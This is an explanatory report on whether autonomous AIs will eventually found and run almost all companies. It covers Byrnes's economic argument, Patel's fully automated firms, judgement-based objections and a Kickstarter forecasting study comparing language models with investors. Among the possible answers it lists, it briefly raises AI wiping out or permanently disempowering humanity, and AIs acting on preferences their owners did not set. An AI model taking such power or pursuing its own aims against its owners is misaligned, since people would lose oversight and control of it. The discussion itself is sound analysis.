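# Will almost all future companies be founded and run by autonomous AIs?

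## The question and the terms it uses

People found and run almost every company today. AI now helps them with work that used to need an experienced colleague, such as planning a product or drafting a contract. It may remain a tool that business people use, or it may take over starting companies and deciding what they do. In July 2024, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether people expect "almost all companies to eventually be founded and run" by AI.

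Byrnes was answering Dileep George, a researcher in AI and neuroscience at Google DeepMind who had earlier co-founded Numenta and Vicarious. George writes on his website that he wants to find out how the brain works and to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any work a capable person can. In *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, an episode of Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, George said that he was building AGI to serve humanity and saw no reason to build it in a way that would make people obsolete. Byrnes shared many of George's technical expectations but doubted that this hope would still make sense once somebody filled in the details.

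Almost anyone can agree that AI should stay a tool, because the word is vague. Asking about companies makes the question more specific. Somebody has to choose what a company sells, risk money on it, hire and dismiss people, and keep making such choices for years while rivals do the same. For each choice, one can ask whether a person or an AI made it. Byrnes (2026) rewrote the argument for a broad audience in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* and offered the question as a way to start a conversation between people who otherwise talk past each other. He changed "AGIs" to "AIs", added a separate reply to readers who think only of today's chatbots, and included one more possible answer, a worldwide ban on AI research.

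### The roles in a company

Founding a company means finding an opportunity, committing money to it and setting up the organisation that pursues it. For example, the founder of a small online bicycle-light shop noticed that cyclists kept complaining about lights that failed in the rain, put £10,000 into the idea, registered a company and found a factory. An aunt put in another £10,000, so the shop has two owners, who can replace its managers and have a right to whatever is left after the shop has paid everyone else. A director has the legal duties of that post and appoints the chief executive. The chief executive runs the shop, which means making the continuing decisions on strategy, spending, hiring, prices and products. Two employees answer e-mails and pack parcels. In a business this small, the founder is probably also director and chief executive, so the roles are easy to mistake for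 a single job.

An AI can take over these roles separately. An AI that answers the e-mails replaces a member of staff without changing who runs the shop. If it also sets the prices, reorders stock, buys the advertising and decides when to hire a third packer, it is doing the chief executive's work, even though the founder and the aunt still own everything and the founder is still listed in the company register. An AI could also be the founder, if the aunt gave it £20,000 without a business idea and it found the complaints about wet lights by itself. People could still pack the parcels in all these cases. Ownership and directorship are harder to hand over, because an owner has to be a legal person (an entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued) and the law also determines who may hold a company's formal posts.

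An AI-run company is one in which AI makes the important decisions, regardless of who owns it or signs its papers. A company whose director signs whatever the AI decides is still AI-run.

The startup Skyfall AI has already separated some of these roles. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reported in July that Skyfall planned to buy a small software or e-commerce firm for up to $1 million and let its AI handle pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. By November it had bought three businesses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, monthly revenue had grown 127.7% at one and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another. Because the businesses were already operating when Skyfall bought them, they provide evidence on whether AI can run a company but almost none on whether it can found one.

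### Three degrees of handover

Suppose that in September the shop has to decide how many lights to order for the winter.

An AI acting as an adviser studies past sales and recommends ordering 3,000 units. The founder reads its reasoning, remembers that a competitor is about to hold a sale, and orders 2,000. The founder made the decision, even though the AI may have done nearly all the work.

An AI operator orders stock and changes prices without asking, and a person approves only the large decisions, such as any purchase above £5,000, any lease and any dismissal. Skyfall AI described its product, Steve, similarly in a press release of November 2026, saying that Steve runs the business while a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. The company also calls Steve autonomous, but in a looser sense than Byrnes needs.

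A fully autonomous operator chooses its goals, plans and actions without a person approving each important decision. It may order the 3,000 lights, rent a second warehouse, or conclude that the bicycle light business is declining and switch the shop to selling something else, and the founder and the aunt find out from the accounts. They can still close the shop, but they don't run it, just as a shareholder in an airline doesn't run the airline.

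George's hope easily fits the case where the AI is an adviser, and Byrnes's question is about full autonomy. The case where a person approves large decisions is harder to classify, because it depends on the quality of the oversight, meaning a person's review of the AI's decisions with the power to change or stop them. A founder who receives three requests a month and looks into each of them is in charge of the shop. If three hundred arrive every day and the founder clicks "yes" to all of them, the AI is running the shop, even though the software and the company's papers are the same. Byrnes makes a similar point about a firm with millions of AIs, where understanding what just one of them was doing, and why, would be a large research project for an employee. He thinks the word "tools" no longer fits such AIs.

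### What Byrnes means by AGI

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) uses "AGI" to mean AI that can learn and do essentially any work a capable person can, including work nobody has done before. His list of what it could do begins with founding and running new companies, and also includes research and learning new skills.

The part about work nobody has done before matters most. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, which rents out computing power over the internet, because none existed. Bezos and his employees invented it years later. Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one for less than the wage. A list of Bezos's tasks drawn up in 1994 would have left out the cloud business. When a reader urged the task-based approach on Byrnes,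 he replied that automating every task Bezos had ever performed would not even begin to automate Bezos, whose value lay in working out what to do next.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, compares this view with two more familiar ones. Many economists expect people to do new research and development each time they want AI to work in a new industry. Many researchers who expect AGI to grow out of today's systems think AI will eventually do that work itself. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it, just as eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and those who want to learn industrial design can do so without a new one. His test for AGI is therefore whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help at any point. In 2025 he judged existing AI to be nowhere near that. In an earlier version of the idea, Byrnes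 (2024), in the FAQ *Artificial General Intelligence*, imagined giving an AI seed capital and asking it to start a company, which it would do as well as the best chief executive who works only remotely. He added that one could run millions of copies of it, which is the starting point of the economic argument.

Not everyone uses the term "AGI" this way. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, complain that people who talk about AGI do not agree on what it is, and they consider the concept flawed even in its most coherent form. Four researchers argue in a *Nature* commentary, discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that existing systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. One could accept that and still hold that no AI can yet build a large company alone, so whether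 current systems count as AGI does little to answer the question of this report. A reader of Byrnes's FAQ objected that agency comes in degrees and that present systems would gradually become what Byrnes describes as they gained longer memories, robot bodies and better reasoning.

That objection relates to a real dispute about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Byrnes expects that LLMs will never found and run companies as well as the best people do, partly because of how they learn. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he observes that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, because twenty years of work change the brain itself. An LLM's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while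 people use it, and new material only enters the text it has in view. So he predicts that a model that had never been trained on linear algebra could not build on the subject after being given the textbooks. Nobody had tested this when he wrote. One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and could be trained to use them well. Another pointed to recent methods that turn a document directly into a change in the weights. Byrnes warns against taking his argument as proof that LLMs cannot reach superintelligence.

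He estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and see LLMs as lying on a continuous path to superintelligence. Some researchers outside those fields share his view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, is working on designs loosely inspired by the brain.

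The dispute matters less to the question about companies than one might expect, because that question covers AI of any kind, and Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that some physical system can do the work. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new kind of AI doesn't make AGI remote; how far off it is depends on how much of the design would have to be new.

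### "Almost all" and "eventually"

"Almost all companies" can mean most companies by count, most by revenue, or most of the decisions that companies make. These measures can differ widely. In an economy of 1,000 companies, 990 might take in £10,000 a year each and the other ten £10 million each. If AI ran the 990 small companies and people ran the rest, AI would run 99% of companies, but those companies would take in only about 9% of the revenue.

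Now suppose all 1,000 companies have a human chief executive, but AI makes 999 of every 1,000 decisions, covering prices, orders and customers' complaints. People run every company, at least on paper. Whether AI actually runs them depends on which decisions are left to the person. If those include whether to drop the main product or sell the firm, and the person really thinks about them, the company is not AI-run.

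The count also depends on where one company ends and the next begins. Byrnes imagines a conglomerate, "Everything, Inc.", whose AIs start tens of thousands of ventures under a single legal umbrella, which an official register might list as one company. He doesn't specify which of the three readings he means, and someone could reasonably answer yes if the measure is revenue but no if it is the number of companies.

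The word "future" in the 2026 title narrows the question a little. If an AI takes over a bakery that a family opened in 1950, the AI runs it, but the family still founded it. AIs can have founded almost all companies only once new companies far outnumber the surviving older ones.

The question asks what will happen eventually and sets no date. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody really knows, and the guess was about the technology, not about companies. Without a deadline, "no" is harder to defend, because anyone who gives that answer has to point to an obstacle that lasts. A law that kept AI out of business for forty years and then lapsed would only postpone a "yes".

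### The possible answers

Leaving aside the objection that applies only to LLMs, there are seven:

1. No, because the ablest people will keep an edge over any AI in business.
2. No, because AI will draw level with people and never pull ahead.
3. No, because the law will forbid AI to found or run companies.
4. No, because people who start businesses will want to stay in charge and will turn to AI for advice.
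5. No, because the world will permanently ban AI research before any AI could do a chief executive's job.
6. No, because AI will wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, and will then have no use for companies as we know them.
7. Yes.

Byrnes expects either the research ban or the end of companies, and thinks the end of companies much more likely. His answer is not "yes", though his arguments against the answers from ability, law and preference can give that impression. He says he does not even expect AI founders and chief executives. He wanted to challenge a picture of the future familiar from *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*, in which powerful AI exists and people are still the protagonists.

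## The economic case that AIs will found and run almost every company

If companies survive and AI research continues, Byrnes thinks economic pressure will eventually put AIs in charge of almost all of them. His reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Founding and running companies takes skill, and some people have much more of it than others.
2. Human brains have this skill, so a physical system can have it, and an AI could have it too.
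3. Nothing suggests that the best human founders are as good as any founder could be.
4. Anyone who has software with this skill can copy it, and can keep adding copies as long as there are chips to run them.
5. Copies that make their own decisions would earn so much that somebody will run them in vast numbers, unless something prevents it.
6. So AIs will eventually found and run almost all new companies.

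The argument would hold without the third premise. Byrnes expects AI to become far better at business than anyone alive, but he thinks matching the best humans would be enough. There is only one Jeff Bezos, and he has 24 hours in a day. Software as good as him could run on every suitable chip in the world, and its owners could use the profits to buy more chips. Byrnes imagines millions and then billions of copies competing in every line of business, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

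### Skill, luck and the human ceiling

To show that business takes skill, Byrnes describes how Bezos built Amazon by deciding whom to hire and fire, what to delegate, what to approve, and what to tell investors and politicians. Byrnes says he would do this much worse than Bezos, a 2026 language model would do worse still, and a monkey at a typewriter would do worst of all.

That ranking is hard to dispute, but it only separates very good founders from hopeless ones. Copying a great founder is very valuable only if whatever set that founder apart from other able people would work again. Suppose 1,024 equally able founders each face ten gambles at even odds, and only someone who wins all ten builds a giant company. On average, one will. A thousand copies of that winner would do no better, on average, than a thousand copies of anyone else in the group.

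Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a company's success was luck. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner gets one yes or no for millions of decisions, and can't tell whether the wrong accountant, the research budget or the choice of city caused the bankruptcy. But Branwen also points out that some companies stay much more efficient than others for long periods, which would be odd if luck explained everything. It is therefore safe to assume that skill explains some of a company's success. AI founders would make this testable, because someone could start copies of the same founder in a thousand similar markets and count how often they succeeded.

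The human brain shows that business skill is physically possible, but not what an artificial version would cost or when anyone will build one. Byrnes's question has no deadline, so cost matters more to it than timing.

Byrnes observes that Bezos would be a much better chief executive if he could spend 240 hours a day on his business, and that people also have limited working memory and only one lifetime of experience. These limits are biological, and there is no reason why software should share them. It is less clear how much money the extra thinking would make. A founder who studied the market for bicycle lights for 240 hours a day still wouldn't know whether the winter would be wet, so an AI could think far better than any person and be only slightly more profitable.

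### What copying would do inside a company

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Patel developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, called it casual speculation, and gave himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He thinks people pay too much attention to how smart a single AI will be and too little to the consequences of AIs being digital.

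Copying is the simplest of these advantages. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally direct 200,000 employees. In Patel's example, copies of an "AI Sundar" replace all 30,000 middle managers and set each product's strategy, review the code and negotiate with partners according to a single plan. Because the company trains the AI once and uses it thousands of times, it can afford to train the AI to expert level in every relevant field. It can also copy a team that has already worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel thinks each further copy would cost pennies, though that depends on the price of computing.

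Elon Musk's experience supports the idea that a leader's time is scarce. In a 2026 interview with Patel and John Collison on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Musk said that his companies employ 200,000 people and that managing their details himself would take thousands of hours a day. But his experience with hiring is a reason to doubt that talent copies well. He had expected people hired from Google or Apple to succeed immediately, and they didn't. He also said that the team that can manage a company of 50 people is not always the one that can manage 5,000. If skill depends that much on its surroundings, a copy of someone who succeeded at one company can fail at another. Copying the whole team helps, but the copies still lack the original company's customers, brand and supplier contracts.

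Patel also expects the copies to pool what they learn. Pichai sees his company through filtered reports, whereas a central AI could take in every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies had handled. It might do this through written summaries, the copies' internal representations, or direct changes to its weights. Byrnes similarly imagines thousands of instances running companies in parallel and often merging their updates. He accepts that merging would lose something because some lessons only make sense after earlier ones. Merging is also a less secure assumption than copying. Anyone can copy a file, but merging requires an AI that keeps learning deeply from experience, and Byrnes doubts that language models will ever do that. His argument from a tie doesn't depend on merging.

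A board could also buy an AI chief executive more computing to think with, whereas it can't buy a human one more hours. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on its top AI, which could simulate how regulators would respond to a takeover of eBay and then compare a thousand alternatives. To be useful, the simulations would have to resemble the world, and the regulators may not yet have decided how they would respond. Large companies would also gain far more than small ones. If better decisions add 1% to profits, they are worth £100 a year to a firm that earns £10,000 and £1 billion to a firm that earns £100 billion.

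The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you do, to serve your interests. Patel expects copying to solve this problem inside the company, because copies of one AI would all work towards the same thing. But he expects it to get worse between the company and its shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now.

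### Companies that can reproduce

Patel's most ambitious idea comes from Branwen, who asks why the best company of fifty years ago hasn't filled the world with copies of itself. Evolution requires entities that vary, face selection and replicate. Companies vary widely and many fail, but they can't replicate because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. When a large company spins off a division, the new firm may lack whatever made the parent good. Patel replies that an AI company would consist mostly of code, so its owners could duplicate the whole organisation.

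The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, had already asked how strongly selection acts on companies. He used Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary biology:

change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Relative fitness is how much an individual reproduces compared with the rest of the population, and the covariance measures how closely the trait and reproduction rise and fall together. In this simple form the equation holds only if offspring inherit the trait faithfully. DNA passes to offspring with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage stays intact for the 768 generations it needs to spread. But a company's character depends largely on a few senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". Yudkowsky concluded that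 human thought explains nearly all of how companies are organised, and bankruptcy very little.

Exact copying would solve the inheritance problem, but Yudkowsky lists other conditions. Companies have to keep differing from one another, the same traits have to keep paying off, and newcomers have to replace much of the population repeatedly. Perfect copying works against the first condition, because if every company used the same AI, selection would have few differences to act on. Evolution through bankruptcy would also be slow. At five years per generation, 768 generations would take 3,840 years. The practical benefit of copying is more ordinary than Patel's comparison with evolution suggests. An owner who finds a profitable way of working could copy it to a thousand places almost immediately and improve it deliberately instead of waiting for companies to fail.

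### Whether people slow a company down

All these advantages would help human-run companies too. The founder of the bicycle-light shop could ask an AI as good as Bezos for advice and still make the decisions. The argument holds only if companies earn more when AIs make the decisions than when AIs advise the humans who make them.

Musk is sure that they will. In the same interview he predicted that companies made up purely of AI and robots would vastly outperform any company with people in the loop, and that this would happen very quickly. He said that "computer" was once a job title, and that skyscrapers full of people did calculations that a spreadsheet on a laptop does today. Having people work out some of the cells by hand, he argued, would only make the spreadsheet worse.

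The spreadsheet comparison suits work that has a right answer and that machines do faster. A company deciding what to sell next year has no such answer to check against. Whether a person adds anything to that decision is the point in dispute, and the comparison assumes that they don't. Musk also sells AI and robots. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks that some of Musk's statements deserve trust but that his timelines mean nothing. Musk said in the interview that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, and Mowshowitz noted that the prediction market Manifold gave this a 19% chance.

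The shortage of human attention is a better reason to expect autonomy. Suppose a million people are willing and able to run a company with an AI adviser, and each can manage only one. If there are profitable openings for ten million companies, nine million are left for anyone willing to let an AI run them. This is the idea behind Byrnes's "Everything, Inc.", and the argument holds even if AI is no better than the people it works alongside. It assumes that the openings exist and that a person with good AI advisers couldn't manage ten companies at once.

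Leaving people out also saves their pay. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined combining a successful machine investor with a fund that runs entirely on software. Customers would send it money and might get more back a few years later, with no person involved at any stage. Hedge fund managers get rich from their share of the returns, so a fund without them would have an advantage even if it invested no better. For ordinary companies, this saving matters mainly when they are small. A manager who costs £100,000 a year takes up a tenth of a £1 million budget but only a millionth of a £100 billion one.

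Byrnes relies on the rule that whatever is technically possible and enormously profitable will happen eventually if no countervailing forces stop it. The rule is plausible, but it doesn't show that those forces will be weak. They could include laws, owners who like being in charge, and the fear of losses that nobody understands.

### A gradual route

People can hand a company over to AIs in small steps. *A brief history of the automated corporation* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this happening in a fictional history told from 2041. Cotton-Barratt states that it is not a prediction.

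In the story, workers in the late 2020s consult AI more and more, and managers rearrange the work into forms that are easy to automate. In the early to mid-2030s, AI advises companies on what to automate next. People watch these systems closely at first, then deal only with high-level decisions. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. A few years later, many companies have a human board and some human employees but almost no human managers, and slower rivals are going out of business because they can't match these companies' prices.

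AIs start founding companies later than they start running them. Management consultancies are the first to use AI to found companies, because they have the best data on what has worked elsewhere. By 2041 AI proposes the basic case for a clear majority of new companies and builds their core systems. Every country except two small ones still requires human directors, though many of those directors let AI do most of their work. Companies that no human controls even in theory remain very rare.

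The AIs in this story are specialised systems called up briefly for particular tasks, rather than artificial versions of Bezos. Cotton-Barratt's narrator says that people had expected person-like agents and got automated workflows instead. If that is possible, AI-run companies don't depend on anyone building the kind of AGI that Byrnes describes. The story is weakest where it moves from automating existing work to inventing new businesses. It attributes that step to data on successful management, but such data would have been little help to someone inventing cloud computing. The story shows that the steps fit together, but because it is fiction, it gives no evidence that they will happen.

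### How long a growth advantage would take

A simple model shows what competition alone could do. Suppose the total revenue of AI-run companies grows at a rate *a* and that of human-run companies at a rate *h*. After *t* years, the ratio of AI-run to human-run revenue has multiplied by

e^((*a* − *h*)*t*)

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the two rates matters. If AI-run companies begin with 0.1% of all revenue, the ratio is 1 to 999. At 99% it is 99 to 1, which is 98,901 times as large. The natural logarithm of 98,901 is about 11.5, so the change takes 11.5 years divided by the gap.

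| Gap in yearly growth | Years from 0.1% to 50% | Years from 0.1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 345 | 575 |
| 20 percentage points | 35 | 57.5 |
| 100 percentage points | 6.9 | 11.5 |

These are continuous rates, so a gap of 100 percentage points multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 every year. The model is Price's equation applied to two kinds of company. The AI-run share, *s*, rises at the rate (*a* − *h*)*s*(1 − *s*), which is the covariance between whether a company is AI-run and how fast it grows.

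The starting share makes little difference. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% adds 11.5 years when the gap is 20 points. How long the gap lasts matters much more, because the yearly gaps have to add up to 1,150 percentage points before almost all companies are AI-run. Suppose AI-run companies start with an advantage of 100 points, which steadily halves every year as human-run rivals buy the same AI as an adviser. The gaps then never add up to more than about 144 points, and the AI-run share levels off at around 0.4%.

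Growth also can't easily explain a change as fast as the one in Cotton-Barratt's story. To go from 0.1% of revenue in 2032 to 60% in 2041 by growth alone, AI-run companies would need to grow about 81 points faster than other companies every year. In the story, most of the change comes from existing companies handing over their own management. The model leaves out these conversions, which can make AI-run companies common even if none of them grows faster than its rivals, but don't make AIs the founders.

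If AI-run companies have no growth advantage, their share of revenue in the model stays at 0.1% forever. Their share of new companies could still become very large. If people found one million companies a year and AIs begin to found 99 million, AIs found 99% of new companies in the first year, even if each one does only as well as a company started by a person. Byrnes's argument from a tie depends on the number of companies AIs found in this way, so it requires enough customers for all of them.

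Readers raised this problem in the comments on Byrnes's *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. One objected that extra demand has to come from somewhere. Byrnes answered that a growing population of AGIs would buy more as well as produce more, just as a growing human population does. Another reader said that people buy things for their own sake, while an AI has no obvious use for films or fast cars. Byrnes replied that AIs could spend money on ambitious projects that people had given them, such as curing cancer, much as Bezos puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company, Blue Origin. The reader still objected that an AI working for its owners can spend only as they want, unless it has preferences of its own.

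Byrnes's reply shows that an economy full of AIs needn't run out of things to buy. But the reply works best if the AIs control money and have large projects to spend it on, which assumes much of the independence that the argument is meant to establish. If the AIs can sell only to people, most of the 99 million new companies would compete for the same customers.

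## The view that people will stay as good or better at business

The economic argument fails if AI can never do what good founders do. Byrnes suspects that most people who expect this haven't thought through what powerful AI would mean, but economists and management scholars have developed a stronger version of the view. They point out that the decisions that determine whether a company succeeds often concern things nobody can put odds on.

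### Uncertainty without odds

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People facing a risk can work out the probability of each outcome, as an insurer does with house fires, but people facing uncertainty can't. The bicycle-light shop faces a risk when it orders stock for the winter, because it can estimate the odds of a wet November from weather records. It faces uncertainty about whether cyclists will still buy separate lights in ten years or expect every bicycle to have them built in. Knight thought that lasting profit came from uncertainty, because companies can insure against a known risk and treat the premium as an ordinary cost.

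*Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment* (Foss and Klein, 2012) describes entrepreneurship as judgement under this kind of uncertainty. Their earlier work, *Entrepreneurship and the Economic Theory of the Firm* (2004), linked judgement to ownership. Machines and buildings have many possible uses, and nobody can list them all in advance. Someone who thinks of a new use will struggle to sell the idea, because buyers can't check it until somebody has tried it. It is easier to buy the machines and experiment. The person who exercises the judgement therefore usually owns the assets and bears the loss if the idea fails.

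Klein applied this theory to AI in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026). He distinguishes original judgement, which means setting goals and taking responsibility for the outcome, from derived judgement, which means working within goals someone else has set. Klein thinks AI excels at derived judgement, such as recommending prices, but can't choose the goals its calculations serve.

Even if Klein is right, AIs could found and run almost every company. Suppose the aunt gives an AI £20,000 and tells it to earn as much as it legally can. She has set the goal, and she loses the money if the company fails. The AI is pursuing her goal when it chooses bicycle lights, finds a factory and later drops the product. A hired chief executive also works towards the owners' goals. Klein's distinction gives a reason to expect people to remain owners, but not founders or chief executives, unless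 people are also better at choosing the means.

Knight's distinction doesn't show that people have better business judgement than AIs. If nobody can calculate whether cyclists will want separate lights, a human founder can't either. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) goes further and argues that, by any testable standard, the claim that AI lacks entrepreneurial judgement is already being falsified.

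### The Wright brothers' belief

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives a reason why people might do better than AI under uncertainty. AI learns from past data, so its beliefs follow the evidence it has received. People can believe something that the evidence doesn't support, or even contradicts, and then produce the missing evidence. The paper calls this mismatch between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry and argues that new knowledge depends on it.

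The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte found that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, which seemed to rule out a machine carrying a person. The physicist Lord Kelvin had no faith in the idea. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's attempt failed publicly, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who deferred to the experts would have given up. In a 1900 letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur Wright called himself "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

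The belief led the brothers to ask different questions. They divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed, but the Wrights studied how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They obtained records of earlier attempts, built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and found that Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. Felin and Holweg think the most valuable business opportunities also require this kind of theory to guide what people test. They add that companies using the same prediction software will tend to reach the same conclusions, so none of them will gain an advantage from it.

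The example doesn't show that an AI couldn't have done this. The paper acknowledges that the case was deliberately chosen as one in which the stubborn believers were right, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also had conviction. LeConte also reasoned badly from his data, because the weight of birds is weak evidence of what a wing with an engine can lift. The Wrights paid close attention to evidence, and their confidence grew as they studied how flight worked.

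A founder can also test an idea without believing in it. Suppose a new kind of bicycle light has a 1% chance of success, a trial costs £10,000, and success would be worth £5 million. On average the trial would bring in £50,000, so an AI that expects the light to fail should still run it. Under Knight's uncertainty, nobody would know either the 1% or the £5 million. But a human founder would be guessing too, so the comparison would depend on whose guesses turn out better over many attempts.

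### Language models and any possible AI

Many of these arguments concern large language models. Felin and Holweg wrote in 2024 that such a model can't generate new knowledge or solve new problems. That was too sweeping, because AI systems now discover physical laws and generate new hypotheses, as Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde note in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026). McBride makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), he argues that language models are powerful because they master the patterns in existing text, and that this strength becomes a weakness when the task is a strategic or scientific breakthrough.

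Byrnes shares these doubts about language models, but he concludes only that somebody will have to build a different kind of AI. George, whose hopes for AI prompted the original question, agrees. According to Byrnes, George compares the companies behind language models to the makers of airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers, whose approach performed worse at first. Both could accept everything the sceptics say about language models and still expect somebody to build an AI with the missing ability.

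The claim that no AI will ever reason about causes as humans do needs a different argument. Felin and Holweg say that AI can't mimic human causal reasoning "at least presently", but they also reject the idea that human thought is a form of computation. Byrnes usually replies that the brain proves a physical system can reason this way, which doesn't fully answer them. A brain could be physical and still do something that no program can reproduce, and the economic argument depends on the AI being a program because programs are cheap to copy.

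Even so, the paper doesn't identify anything in the Wrights' work that a program couldn't do. A program can divide a problem into parts, notice that two sets of measurements disagree, and design an experiment to find out why. The paper also says that living things have the relevant abilities in different forms, and cites the surprising behaviour and problem solving of fruit flies. If much simpler nervous systems have some version of these abilities, it is harder to believe that engineers will never be able to build them.

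### Local knowledge, trust and a body

Founders also depend on knowing particular places and people. The founder of the light shop may know which factory manager exaggerates, without being able to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs explain in *Transformative AI and Firms* that older automation couldn't handle tacit knowledge because programmers had to write down every rule. Machine learning removes that limit because the machine learns from data. What one machine learns is also easy to transfer to another, whereas people's tacit knowledge mostly stays with them.

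Byrnes replies that an AI could gain a thousand lifetimes of business experience by running many companies in parallel. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would lack general experience, but a weaker answer to the claim about local knowledge. An AI that has run 10,000 other shops knows a lot about factory managers, but it doesn't yet know whether this one exaggerates. It would have to deal with him for a while, as the founder did. That would slow the AI down at first, but it wouldn't give people a permanent advantage.

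Human founders may also have an advantage in personal trust. Business Monthly's *Can AI Overcome The Risks Of Entrepreneurship?* reports the view that they form deeper relationships with customers and partners than AI can. Foss, Klein and Murtinu argue in *Entrepreneurial judgment, uncertainty, and resource mobilization* that founders often struggle to win over investors, even when their incentives align, because the two sides have different beliefs about a new and complex project.

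People can become attached to an AI. Byrnes points to the bitter complaints from users when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o, even though he considered the chatbot forgetful and it had no expressive face or body. But a lender mostly wants to know whether the borrower will repay. If a thousand copies of an AI have borrowed money and repaid it, the next copy has a better record than any first-time human founder. A fraud by one copy, however, could ruin the credit of all the others.

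An AI's lack of a body matters less. Byrnes cites a robot, built by students from about $30,000 worth of parts, that can vacuum, make coffee and do laundry when a person controls it remotely. He thinks robots mainly need better software now. An AI could also hire someone to carry a camera and microphone and tell them what to say. Byrnes adds that if Jeff Bezos never left his house again, he would still easily be in the top 1% of people at making money from a new company.

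These replies deal well with physical presence and partly with trust, but they don't address judgement. An AI with a friendly human representative can still choose the wrong product. Experience gained in parallel is more relevant to judgement, but it helps only if lessons from old businesses apply to a new one.

### Tests against managers and investors

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), an early direct comparison of human and AI business judgement, reports a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's ratings of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. This agreement doesn't show that either the model or the investors were right.

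Csaszar and colleagues therefore asked for predictions about outcomes nobody knew yet. In the autumn of 2025 they selected 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the training data of the language models they tested ended. The researchers gave every participant anonymous summaries of about 500 words and asked which projects would raise the most money. Nineteen language models each made 870 comparisons, pairing every project with every other in both orders. The same 870 comparisons were divided among 346 people with management experience, who typically made three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology.

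The table shows how well each ranking matched the money the projects raised. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The last column is the total raised by a participant's five favourites, divided by the total raised by the five most successful projects.

| Participant | Correlation with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
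| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Twelve of the models ranked the projects better than the best investor did. Averaging that investor's ranking with Gemini's made the forecast worse than Gemini's alone, lowering the correlation to 0.67. The best person's accuracy is given as about 60% in the paper's discussion but 67% in its results. The University of Michigan's article on the study, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026), repeats the lower figure.

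The result is less decisive than it appears in the table. The gap between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, so a gap this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. The researchers also picked the best of 19 models but the best of only three investors, and the best of 19 is more likely to have been lucky. When they repeated the test with 26 other projects, the GPT-5 models and Gemini again did well, but no people took part. Combined, the managers were poor at ranking the whole list but about as good as the leading models at finding the big successes. That finding depends on very few projects, because one of the 30 raised more than a third of all the money.

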